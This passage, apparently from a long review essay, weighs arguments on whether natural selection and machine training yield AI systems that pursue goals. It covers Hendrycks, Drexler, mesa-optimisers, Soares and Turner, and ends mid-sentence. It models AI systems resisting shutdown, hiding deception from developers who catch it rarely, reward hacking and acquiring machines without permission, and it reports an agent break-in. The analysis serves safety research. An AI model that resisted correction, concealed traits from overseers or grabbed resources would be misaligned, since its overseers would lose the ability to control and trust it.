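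He also thinks it would be useless. He wants an AI that could protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs, and he doesn't know of any theorem whose truth would do that. The AI might advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but it would advance his own research by perhaps a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If Alice let the AI suggest theorems about how to design a safe AI, it might slip something harmful into the design.

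Bob's standard is very demanding. A mathematician would be delighted to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, even if the answer didn't save anyone. The existence claim doesn't require the machine to be useful. But each of Alice's precautions removes something a customer might have paid for, which matters a great deal for the selection claim.

### Whether capability can be separated from agency

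Genewein and colleagues include Legg and Hutter, whose formula scores an intelligent system by the rewards it collects. The group nevertheless writes that it is theoretically possible to separate high cognitive ability from agency, and that an AI may not strictly need to be an agent to achieve superhuman performance. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous, partly because human supervision is slow and expensive.

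Their report also describes a theoretical reason to think that much of an agent's ability could be separated from its pursuit of goals. AIXI, an imaginary agent, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. It predicts the results of its actions by considering every computable environment, then plans to get the most reward. Recent work suggests that the part that predicts could in principle do most of AIXI's difficult computation. No computer can run AIXI, so this is only indirect evidence about real systems. If something similar is true of them, most of a superhuman agent's ability could lie in a component that pursues no goals, and anyone who had that component would need to add comparatively little to make an agent.

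## Whether natural selection produces beings that pursue fitness

Engineers can try to leave goals out of a system, but the first minds evolved without a designer. The evolved minds we know best want things in the material world, such as food, safety and mates. Some writers conclude that selection always produces minds with such goals, and that it will do so in machines once they compete to survive.

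### Existence as the only final goal

Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that every agent has the same final goal, to exist in a competitive world. In his view, an apple tree makes juicy apples because people then look after it and its genes survive, and an AI makes paperclips because its creators would otherwise turn it off. Omohundro described a chess robot that wants to survive so that it can play chess, but Berglas thinks the robot would play chess in order to survive.

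He supports the claim with a story in which several superintelligent paperclip makers have escaped human control. One of them accidentally loses its interest in paperclips. Because it no longer wastes effort on them, it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. He compares an AI's first goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but never rights itself once it falls.

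Berglas's argument works only if wanting paperclips is a handicap during the competition. Suppose one AI in a million has lost the goal and can therefore copy itself 1% faster in each round. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds. But a clever paperclip maker could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left. The AIs without the goal would then have no advantage and would remain one in a million. The paperclip makers would also have a reason to protect their goal from accidental changes. Berglas can correctly reply that even a tiny handicap is enough if the competition lasts long enough, but he would have to show that the handicap exists.

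The word "goal" is also a problem because it can confuse why a system survives with what the system pursues. Berglas says that an AI need not consciously choose to survive, any more than an apple tree does. He also gives the example of a theorem prover inside a larger program. When a better prover becomes available, someone installs it and the old one effectively dies. He adds that it makes no difference whether a person or the program itself makes the switch. Provers do compete to exist, in that the one that proves theorems best survives, but nothing in the example implies that a prover pursues its own survival.

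### Hendrycks's argument and Lewontin's conditions

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a more careful version of the argument. He claimed that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

For the first claim he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. As Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain, the conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for evolution by natural selection:

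- *Variation.* Individuals differ. A company may train many versions of the prover, for example.
- *Heredity.* New individuals resemble the ones they came from. The next prover may start from the code and training data of the last.
- *Differential fitness.* Some variants leave more copies than others. The company runs its best prover on a thousand machines and deletes the rest.

None of this requires DNA, so Hendrycks is surely right that selection of some kind acts on AI systems.

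Hendrycks's second claim depends on his definition of "selfish". He counts a system's behavior as selfish if it spreads the system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system intends. An AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed can therefore be selfish without knowing what a person is. This argument doesn't need Berglas's claim about what every agent ultimately wants, and Hendrycks's conclusion could be true of a system that wants nothing.

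He expects selfish behaviour to spread because it often works. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught. The second will sometimes do better, and companies will copy it. Similarly, a business is more likely to keep using an AI it has come to depend on than one it could easily do without.

### The Price equation

Whether such traits spread depends on how they affect copying. The geneticist George Price found an equation for this, which says nothing about genes or biology:

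Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar means the average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. In the last term, E means the average over individuals and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its copies, so the term is zero if every copy is exact.

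Suppose that half of all AI systems resist shutdown. Let z be 1 for these and 0 for the others. Resisting shutdown raises the copying rate from 1.0 to 1.1, so the average rate is 1.05. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

(0.5 × 1.1) − (1.05 × 0.5) = 0.025.

Dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.024, so the share of systems that resist shutdown rises from 50% to 52.4%.

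Now suppose that developers dislike the trait and copy those systems at a rate of only 0.9. The covariance becomes −0.025 and the average rate 0.95, so the share falls to 47.4%. The difference grows if the process continues:

| Copying rate with the trait | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 25.9% |

Developers can also change the systems they copy, and the last term accounts for those changes. If the trait still raises copying to 1.1, but retraining removes it from one in twenty of the new copies, the last term is about −0.026. That slightly more than cancels the gain from selection, so the share falls to 49.8%.

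Lewontin's conditions hold in the first and last rows of the table, yet the trait spreads in one and declines in the other. To predict whether AI systems will come to resist shutdown, we therefore need to know what determines which systems get copied, not only that selection is at work.

### Acting as if fitness were the goal

Even when a trait does spread, the individuals that have it may not be trying to spread anything. The biologist Alan Grafen studied how far we can treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and used the Price equation to prove several links between selection and optimisation. If every organism does as well as its available options allow, we should expect no change in the frequency of any gene, and no available mutant could spread. Conversely, if selection is changing no gene frequencies and no available mutant could spread, every organism is doing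 the best it can.

This helps explain why biologists learn so much by asking what a behaviour is for. But the links don't show that organisms pursue fitness, since a dandelion can scatter its seeds in the best available way without wanting anything.

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks Grafen's links show even less. He and Cédric Paternotte point out that the links hold no matter how severely genes and development limit the alternatives. If a species can grow only short legs or very short legs, an animal with short legs has the best legs available, but it may still be too slow to escape predators. The links therefore don't establish that selection will produce well-adapted behaviour. Okasha still thinks it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent with a goal, provided its traits work together towards a single end. Conflict between its genes, for instance, would weaken the case for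 doing so.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby describe organisms as *executing adaptations* rather than pursuing fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Organisms use their adaptations whether or not they still help. Humans like sugar because sweet foods were a good source of energy when food was scarce, and we still like it when it makes us ill.

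A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is raising another bird's young, but it may still be pursuing fitness. It could want descendants and mistakenly believe that the chick is its own, just as Levine's drone might have a sensible goal and a bad map. To rule out this kind of mistake, we need a case where the organism knows what it's doing.

### Contraception and celibacy

People usually use contraception because they know it prevents pregnancy. Someone whose final goal was to leave as many descendants as possible would rarely have a reason to use it. For most of human history sex led to children, so selection could favour a desire for sex without any desire for fitness. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, much as a faulty checking program lets a system score highly without producing valid proofs. People's choice to use it shows that they wanted sex rather than descendants.

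Parents who pursue fitness might still choose a small family, because giving each child a better start may lead to more grandchildren. That could explain some small families, but not a decision to have no children.

Childless people may also spread their genes by helping relatives reproduce, as sterile worker ants do. But a child carries half of a parent's genes, while a niece or nephew carries only a quarter of an aunt's or uncle's. To make up for each child he doesn't have, a monk would have to help his relatives produce two extra nieces or nephews. A monk who leaves his family for a distant monastery is unlikely to do that.

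The best reply is that modern contraception is too recent for evolution to have responded. Boudry and Friederich note that infant mortality and then birth rates have fallen sharply in one country after another, which has weakened natural selection among people. But if some people inherit a stronger desire for children as such, and have more children because of it, that desire should become more common. Selection might eventually produce people who pursue something much closer to fitness. The delay could be far shorter in AI because, as Hendrycks points out, many generations of software could pass in the time it takes a person to grow up.

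Anyone who makes this reply concedes that a product of selection need not pursue fitness now. The reclusive mathematician is an example. She inherited her curiosity and patience from ancestors who all had at least one child. If she has no children, her line of descent ends, but she doesn't become any worse at mathematics. People like her can keep appearing in every generation because the same genes may help her relatives or combine differently in them.

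Her life therefore counts against the claim that selection makes minds pursue fitness, but much less against the selection claim. She still has to eat, and she inherited an appetite. Selection gave her several goals about the material world because an animal without any soon starves. That reason doesn't apply to a prover, which doesn't have to find its own electricity.

### How AI development differs from evolution

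Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (substantially revised in January 2026) contrasts animal evolution with AI development. Animals have to keep themselves alive long enough to reproduce, and their mental abilities evolved because they helped with that. AI developers select settings, designs, training methods and data according to how well the resulting systems perform tasks. They don't try to improve a system's own survival.

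Drexler also thinks that "the system" is often hard to identify. An application may start dozens of models for a brief task and then discard them. Many copies of a model in different places may share what they learn, so the knowledge outlasts any individual copy. Useful ideas also pass between unrelated systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats will never acquire the wings of birds. He thinks we should expect "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and has no aims of its own at other times.

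He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. Language models learn from the writings of people who wanted to live and gain power, and may imitate them. Training through long interaction with an environment can also produce goal-directed behaviour. But he regards such behaviour as the result of choices that developers could make differently, rather than as fundamental. His main worry is that selection will produce systems so good at giving people what they seem to want that they weaken people's judgement.

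He adds that his opponents must show that *every* sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous, while he needs only one workable design that doesn't. He is right that one such design would show that a safe AI is possible, but it wouldn't refute the claim that design selects for goal-seeking systems if developers nearly always built something else.

Drexler compares AI systems with domestic animals, and Boudry and Friederich make the same comparison in more detail. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as for wolves, but breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, often by killing the ones that bit people. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection acts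 on AI, but his prediction of selfishness requires *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the winners for their good behaviour.

This objection seems correct, and the Price equation shows why. The broad meaning includes copying rates of both 1.1 and 0.9, so Hendrycks needs a further argument that the real rate is more like 1.1.

Selection also varies in how closely it resembles the standard biological case, an idea Boudry and Friederich take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Wild animals inherit from one or two parents and mostly change by small, unplanned steps. AI developers borrow from many sources at once, make large changes on purpose and have some idea of what those changes will do. These differences make AI development a less typical case of Darwinian evolution, but not necessarily a safer one. An army could breed AI systems for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting,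 and those systems would still count as domesticated.

### What Hendrycks can say in reply

Hendrycks expects people to have less control over AI than breeders have over dogs. Developers who must keep up with rivals may copy whatever performs best, including systems they would prefer not to use. He therefore sees little value in distinguishing artificial from natural selection when competition determines what developers choose.

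He can also point out that developers select for what they can observe. Suppose a hidden willingness to deceive raises a system's copying rate to 1.1 when developers miss it and lowers it to 0.9 when they catch it. If they catch it with probability d, the average rate is 1.1 − 0.2d, so the trait spreads whenever d is less than one half, even though nobody wants it. Among the deceptive systems, those that hide the trait best leave the most copies.

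In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers a similar objection from three researchers who had warned about "evolvable AI". They argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. He replies that dog breeders always did this, without knowing anything about genes. This is a fair reply to the worry about ignorance, but a highly capable AI, unlike a dog, might work out what people are looking for and fake it.

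Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to undermine its own domestication. They object that the argument is circular, because the AI must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. But the first selfish systems could arise in another way, for example by imitating people or by reasoning about how to achieve some other goal. Selection would then only have to preserve their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich would say that this is no longer a Darwinian explanation of selfishness, and they admit this would be small consolation after a catastrophe.

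In the later essay, Boudry goes further and says that language models don't really deceive anyone, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong. If developers base new models on the ones that pass their tests, a model that passes by deception is more likely to have successors. A goal can also be real without helping its owner propagate, as when a couple using contraception has goals that do nothing to spread their genes.

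Some of his readers answered that AI agents now pursue goals for longer and longer periods, and cited the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That incident may be evidence that current systems pursue goals, but it doesn't show whether anything like natural selection gave them those goals.

The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems are copied, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight over a factory in a walled jungle and the winners print their offspring. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich too would expect robots that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They doubt that an escaped superintelligence would evolve blindly, though, since it could plan its own improvements. Boudry supports a ban on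 releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

### Whether selection favours intelligence for its own sake

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, instead predicts that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, the winners will tend to value intelligence itself, keeping their options open, and understanding the world better. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind.

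The essay mainly argues that a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. As a paperclip maker learns more physics, it may stop thinking in terms of everyday objects. It then has to keep working out which arrangements of matter still count as paperclips, resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and fight off rivals without these burdens. The essay accepts that a paperclip maker could do science and collect computers in the meantime, but argues that this arrangement is unlikely to last because intelligence, unlike a claw, is useful in nearly every way of life.

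The essay doesn't estimate how much effort it takes to keep a narrow goal, so it's hard to say how much of an advantage the rivals would have. The effort should also vary between goals. A valid proof from fixed axioms stays valid whatever the agent learns about matter. An agent that seeks proofs would still have to keep track of what counts as possessing or returning one, but it would have less to translate than a paperclip maker.

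The essay cites birth control, monasteries and the love of abstract mathematics as weak evidence that goals change as minds become more capable. These are good examples of minds no longer pursuing their evolutionary purpose, but they are awkward for an argument about selection because monks, for example, do not have more children than other people.

One commenter objected that ants are very successful without being very intelligent. If small programs can easily copy themselves and take useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of fairly simple ones might defeat a few highly intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. This is reasonable for ants, but it doesn't settle whether many simple programs would defeat a few intelligent ones.

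Other critics said the essay attacks a claim nobody makes, since defenders of the orthogonality thesis can agree that competition favours some goals over others. Another reader noted that an agent that discovers its goal was an accident of training may not care. For example, people know that evolution gave them their love for their children, but few love their children less because of it.

The essay concedes that the crux is whether an agent with a foolish goal could win once and then prevent any further competition. It answers that staying in charge would still require great intelligence. That may be true, but an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, and once it has no rivals, there may be nothing to select against its foolish goal.

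### Menezes's inert machines

Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that whether a superintelligence keeps acting depends on evolution. He illustrates this with a sliding puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. An AI gets a utility of 100 − n if the tiles are in order after n steps, and −n if they aren't. From the starting position in his example, it can solve the puzzle in two steps and get 98.

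Suppose the AI finds a way to rewrite its utility function so that every position is worth infinity. No solution to the puzzle can score higher, so the AI rewrites the function and leaves the tiles alone. Designers could try to protect the function, but a superintelligence would by definition get around any protection people could devise. Menezes concludes that a designed superintelligence will eventually do nothing, but that an evolved one will put its survival before everything else because it is under pressure to persist.

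He concludes that better protection makes a designed AI more dangerous. Such an AI is dangerous in the usual ways while its intelligence is between human level and the level needed to defeat the protection. Better protection lengthens this stage and gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process of its own, whose products would not become inert.

The weak step in Menezes's argument is the AI's decision to rewrite its utility function. If the AI judges that plan by its *present* function, as Omohundro and Häggström would expect, rewriting scores −1 or less, because it takes at least one step and leaves the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. Rewriting scores infinity only if the AI's goal is to make its utility function return a high number, whatever the function is, which is a goal about its own internal state. A designer might create such a goal by mistake, but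 Menezes doesn't show that every designed superintelligence would have it.

Menezes's account of evolved minds has the same gap as Berglas's. Selection removes lineages that stop reproducing, but it doesn't follow that each survivor wants survival most. Menezes himself says that evolution favours the persistence of a type rather than of an individual. He also finds artificial evolution less clear-cut, because people can set up an environment in which programs persist by solving somebody else's problems. A prover that made itself inert wouldn't last long there, because its developers would delete it and copy one that still produced proofs.

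## What machine training selects for

Copying the best provers and deleting the others is a slow way to get a better one. Developers make most of their progress by training, which changes the same system over and over. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the error in the network's output, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little in the better direction. This is gradient descent:

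θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L(θ) is the error, ∇L(θ) lists how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, and η sets the step size. The rule has no term for goals and favours whatever inner workings reduce the error, so its effect depends on what developers count as an error.

### Predicting text

Language models start by learning to predict text. The error for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The error is 1.61 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave it 0.5.

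A language model learns to predict text that people have already written, so nothing it does can affect which word comes next. A plan to acquire a data centre wouldn't help it predict the end of a sentence from 1950. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't reward action in the world, which is why Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to learn from a fixed set of data.

A model trained to predict text could acquire goals indirectly, because people who want things wrote most of the text. It can better predict what a jealous character will do next if it represents what he wants and how he might get it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that a system able to reason about other people's choices could reuse the same machinery to make its own. But a model that applied the jealous man's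 aims to a story about a contented monk would predict that story badly. Training on prediction therefore seems to produce a system that can imitate many goals without favouring any, though later training can strengthen some of them.

### Scoring the outcome

The prover learned by reinforcement learning. It makes a series of choices, and a score R arrives at the end. The simplest method, the policy gradient, raises the average score J(θ) by following

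∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ_t ∇ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the prover took, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability it gave that action, and E is the average over many attempts. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely, in proportion to how well the attempt scored. Developers usually subtract a typical score first, so training makes the actions in a worse-than-usual attempt less likely.

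Every action in an attempt gets the same credit. If a proof succeeds, training reinforces both the useful lemma at step two and the pointless detour at step five. Over many attempts, the detour's credit averages out because it doesn't make success more likely, while the lemma's credit builds up. Training on a final score can therefore reinforce an early step that helps only much later, and choosing such steps is a large part of planning.

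Long tasks also reward recovery from mistakes. Suppose that each step goes wrong 10% of the time and that one mistake ruins the attempt unless the system repairs it. The chance of success is then:

| Steps in the task | Repairs no mistakes | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

The ability to repair mistakes barely affects the score on a one-step task, but it largely determines whether a system succeeds at a twenty-step task, so training reinforces it much more strongly on the longer task. A system that repairs nothing would succeed at a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, which leaves training almost no successes to reinforce. Developers can avoid this by starting with shorter tasks, or with a language model trained on text about how people deal with setbacks.

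Some evidence suggests that persistence and recovery matter in practice. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable work on long tasks. It finds that scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, have a correlation of 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a collection of software-engineering tasks. The result is preliminary, and the correlation may only reflect that better models do better on both tests.

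### The same prover trained twice

Suppose a developer trains the prover twice from the same starting point, with a score of 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Initially, in 1% of its attempts, the prover tries to get a second machine before it begins work, perhaps because the text it was already trained on describes programmers who do this.

In one training setup, the prover works in a sealed environment, where only the text that reaches the proof checker can affect its score. Trying to get a second machine wastes time there, so the prover succeeds in 28% of attempts if it tries that first, compared with 30% if it starts on the proof at once. In the other setup, the prover has software tools and a network connection. Its attempt to get a second machine works, and with two machines it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

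Let p be the probability that the prover goes for the machine, and Δ the difference this makes to its chance of success. For a choice between two actions, the policy gradient changes the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of

η · p(1 − p) · Δ

at each update. With η = 1, the share of attempts in which the prover goes for the machine changes as follows:

| Updates | Sealed environment (Δ = −0.02) | Tools and a network (Δ = +0.20) |
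|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 99% |

The developer asked only for proofs in both cases. The networked prover learned to acquire hardware because doing so led to proofs, which was not true in the sealed environment.

The factor p(1 − p) matters as much as Δ. If the prover had initially gone for the machine once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100, it would have needed about 50,000 updates, instead of about 540, to go for it half the time. Training selects only among behaviours that occur in it, so if the prover had never gone for the machine, training would have had nothing to reinforce, however useful the machine was.

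Training a network only on a narrow task doesn't ensure that what it learns will affect only that task. The same weights produce all of its behaviour, so reinforcing one habit can change what it does in situations that weren't in its training. A theorem prover that has learned to look for a way around every obstacle in a proof might do the same with other obstacles if someone later gives it tools.

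Developers can also penalise behaviour they don't want. Suppose they subtract 0.3 whenever they catch the networked prover taking a machine without permission. If they catch it half the time, taking the machine still earns 0.35 on average, compared with 0.30 for starting work at once, so training reinforces taking it. They would have to catch it more than two-thirds of the time to reverse the effect.

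Developers sometimes reward the means on purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. For example, a developer who expects extra machines to lead to proofs might give the prover a small bonus for each one, but the bonus also rewards the prover for collecting machines that don't lead to proofs.

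We can't tell from the table whether getting the machine is an instrumental goal, a final goal or only a habit. If it is only an instrumental goal, the prover should stop trying to get the machine on problems where it knows that a second machine is useless.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, by Nate Soares (2023), argues that a system good at long tasks will behave as though it wants something. At the time, AI systems were poor at long projects and showed little sign of desires. Soares thought these were nearly the same fact, though some people found the apparent lack of desires reassuring.

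He uses "wanting" to mean roughly persistence despite obstacles, regardless of what, if anything, the system feels. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A long task in the real world means steering a complicated, partly hidden situation to an unusual result.
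2. Surprises will keep upsetting the original plan.
3. A system that drifts to a new target after each surprise will rarely reach the one it started with.
4. A system that succeeds reliably must therefore keep returning to some target, which is what wanting means here.

Soares adds that the system's target may not be the one the developers trained for. If the system has become very good at removing obstacles, people who try to shut it down because its target is wrong become another obstacle for it to remove.

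The argument is strong as long as "wanting" keeps this meaning, because step 4 is then close to a definition. The table of success rates illustrates a similar point. The argument is weaker when it moves on to shutdown. Critics in the comments pointed out that a language model can already suggest ways around obstacles to X when someone asks it for X. It drops X as soon as someone asks for Y instead. Such a system wants things in Soares's sense, but its user can change what it wants with a new sentence, and arguments about AI risk depend on the system having a goal that people can't easily change.

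Soares had argued elsewhere that asking for advice doesn't avoid the problem. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, because its opponent has too many possible replies. It has to work out its moves as the game goes on, and a complicated project requires the same kind of ongoing planning. The critics answered that a user can ask again after each move. As with a predictor in a loop, the user and program together would then have a long-term goal that the program itself might lack.

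They also described a way to train for this. People could rate each hour of the system's work by how promising it looked, instead of waiting six months to score the result. The system would then learn to do work that looks promising to the raters. It might perform worse than a system trained on final results, because raters will miss some steps whose value appears only later, but nobody knows how much worse.

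A review posted under Soares's essay raises another possibility. Even a system with a long-term target can also want to be honest and helpful, and these wants can override the target when they conflict with it, as they often do in people.

### Search that training builds

Soares treats wanting as a matter of behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of a different worry, that training could build something more like a goal *inside* a network. They distinguish being *optimised* from being an *optimiser*. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. An optimiser searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. If training produces a network that does this, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimiser" and its internal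 standard the "mesa-objective".

Training has no need to build a search for tic-tac-toe, since a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly. For more varied tasks, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the range of candidates. It faces N kinds of problem, each of which needs a different strategy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits to whichever problem comes up, and it must divide the remaining bits among the N problems. Each problem then gets

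(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of problem, the best x is 1, so training uses 99 of its 100 bits for ready-made strategies. With twenty kinds, the best x is 10, and training uses all 100 bits for the search. Each problem then gets 10 bits, twice what it would get from ready-made strategies alone. The numbers are invented and the assumptions are crude, but it seems right that the advantage of building something that can work out an answer on the spot grows as the problems become more varied.

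Training that favours compact solutions also favours search. A method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn in a large maze, so such training might produce the method even if it only ever uses one maze. A penalty for slow answers has the opposite effect, since searching takes time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks, which is close to what Drexler recommends.

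A learned search may use the wrong standard. Imagine that training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and that every door in training is red. The agent would earn the same score whether it learned to reach the door or to reach something red, so we can't tell from the score which goal it learned. If it then enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may walk skilfully to a red chair.

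In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were sure that existing systems didn't produce dangerous optimisers of this kind, but offered theoretical reasons why later ones might. Researchers have since found some parts of such optimisers in trained systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which networks trained on a game formed an internal representation of the board. In such studies, researchers alter the representation and check whether the network then plays as if the board had changed. The paper also cites work from 2023 and 2025 that found signs of planning in agents whose designers hadn't built any in. These results make it much more plausible than it was in 2019 that training can produce systems that search, but they don't show that the search serves a lasting goal, or one about anything outside the game.

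### How the wrong wants could arise

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines these ideas. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 3*, building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things, in the sense of steering reliably towards certain outcomes. Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, adds that a desire can help with a task without being aimed at it, as the desire for hot meals helped our ancestors pass on their genes.

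*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also in the supplement, uses squirrels to explain the mismatch. Squirrels hide nuts by instinct, rather than as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in the spring, because the instinct was much easier for evolution to produce. Such a plan would require understanding winter, hunger and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter before any of them could understand these things. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour now, which may be a crude drive. The page suggests that flattery in chatbots is one such drive, because training often rewarded models for pleasing users and seldom distinguished this from helping them.

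*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a formal reason to expect such mismatches. The paper defines a substitute score as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the designer wants, and shows that designers usually can't find such a substitute.

On this account, some trained systems will probably pursue goals their developers did not intend, but those goals need not concern the material world. The sealed prover could acquire only crude drives about proofs, such as a preference for short statements or a particular tactic. The networked prover deals with machines, files and perhaps people, so it has many more chances to acquire drives about them. According to the supplement, a superintelligence's goals will be so strange that our extinction would be a side effect. That prediction holds only if pursuing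 those goals affects the physical world.

### Turner on reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that rewarding a system during reinforcement learning does not necessarily make it want the reward. In the policy-gradient formula, the reward R only sets how much each action's probability changes. R has no further role after the update, and the system may never have represented it at all.

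Turner imagines a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes in its network that detect rubbish, reach for it and find the bin, because those are active when the robot earns the reward. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers the reward, it has no obvious reason to do so. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

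He also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce animals that want fitness. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent in a maze gets a reward only when it reaches the door, and the door is the only red thing in the maze, training selects equally for reaching reward, doors and red things.

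People disagree about how widely Turner's claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern believes reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some programs contain a planner that explicitly searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner also accepts that AIXI, an imaginary agent that earns the most reward possible, would pursue reward for its own sake. His argument is mainly about networks trained by policy gradients, which have no such planner built in.

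Language models also weaken one of Turner's original reasons, which was that a system would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. A language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still argues, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that cheating on tests does not prove it. A system that writes a program to pass a faulty test has found an unintended solution, which is different from caring about the test's score.

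Turner seems right that reward doesn't automatically become the goal. But his argument doesn't rule out goals about the material world, since the robot in his own example ends up with the goal of putting rubbish in the bin. If he is right, a system trained on events in the outside world is more likely to have goals about those events than about its score.

### Pope on evolution

Another objection to the squirrel example is that evolution is a bad guide to AI training, as Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

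Evolution shapes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns for itself. A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Almost all of what it learns is lost at death. Pope thinks human abilities grew suddenly because culture let people pass on some of this learning. In AI training, gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the system's behaviour. Developers don't run billions of steps of inner learning for each step of outer training and then delete the result.

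Pope writes that a developer could repeat evolution's result for the same reasons only by creating an inner learner whose standard of success ignored human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares predicting from evolution to fearing that new cars will explode because an earlier maker used landmines as hubcaps.

Pope's argument is a good objection to inferring from people's use of birth control that AI systems will probably go against their training. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect their own analogy with evolution to hold up under close scrutiny. But the red door example requires only that two goals earn the same score in training, and doesn't depend on evolution or an inner learner. Pope's argument therefore removes some of the support for the book's account but leaves its main mechanism in place.

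### Why a world model is not yet a goal

Richens and colleagues have proved that any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the broad use of this term for video generators, simulators and much else. In the theorem, it means an approximation to the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

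The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

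An observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate every probability with an error of at most

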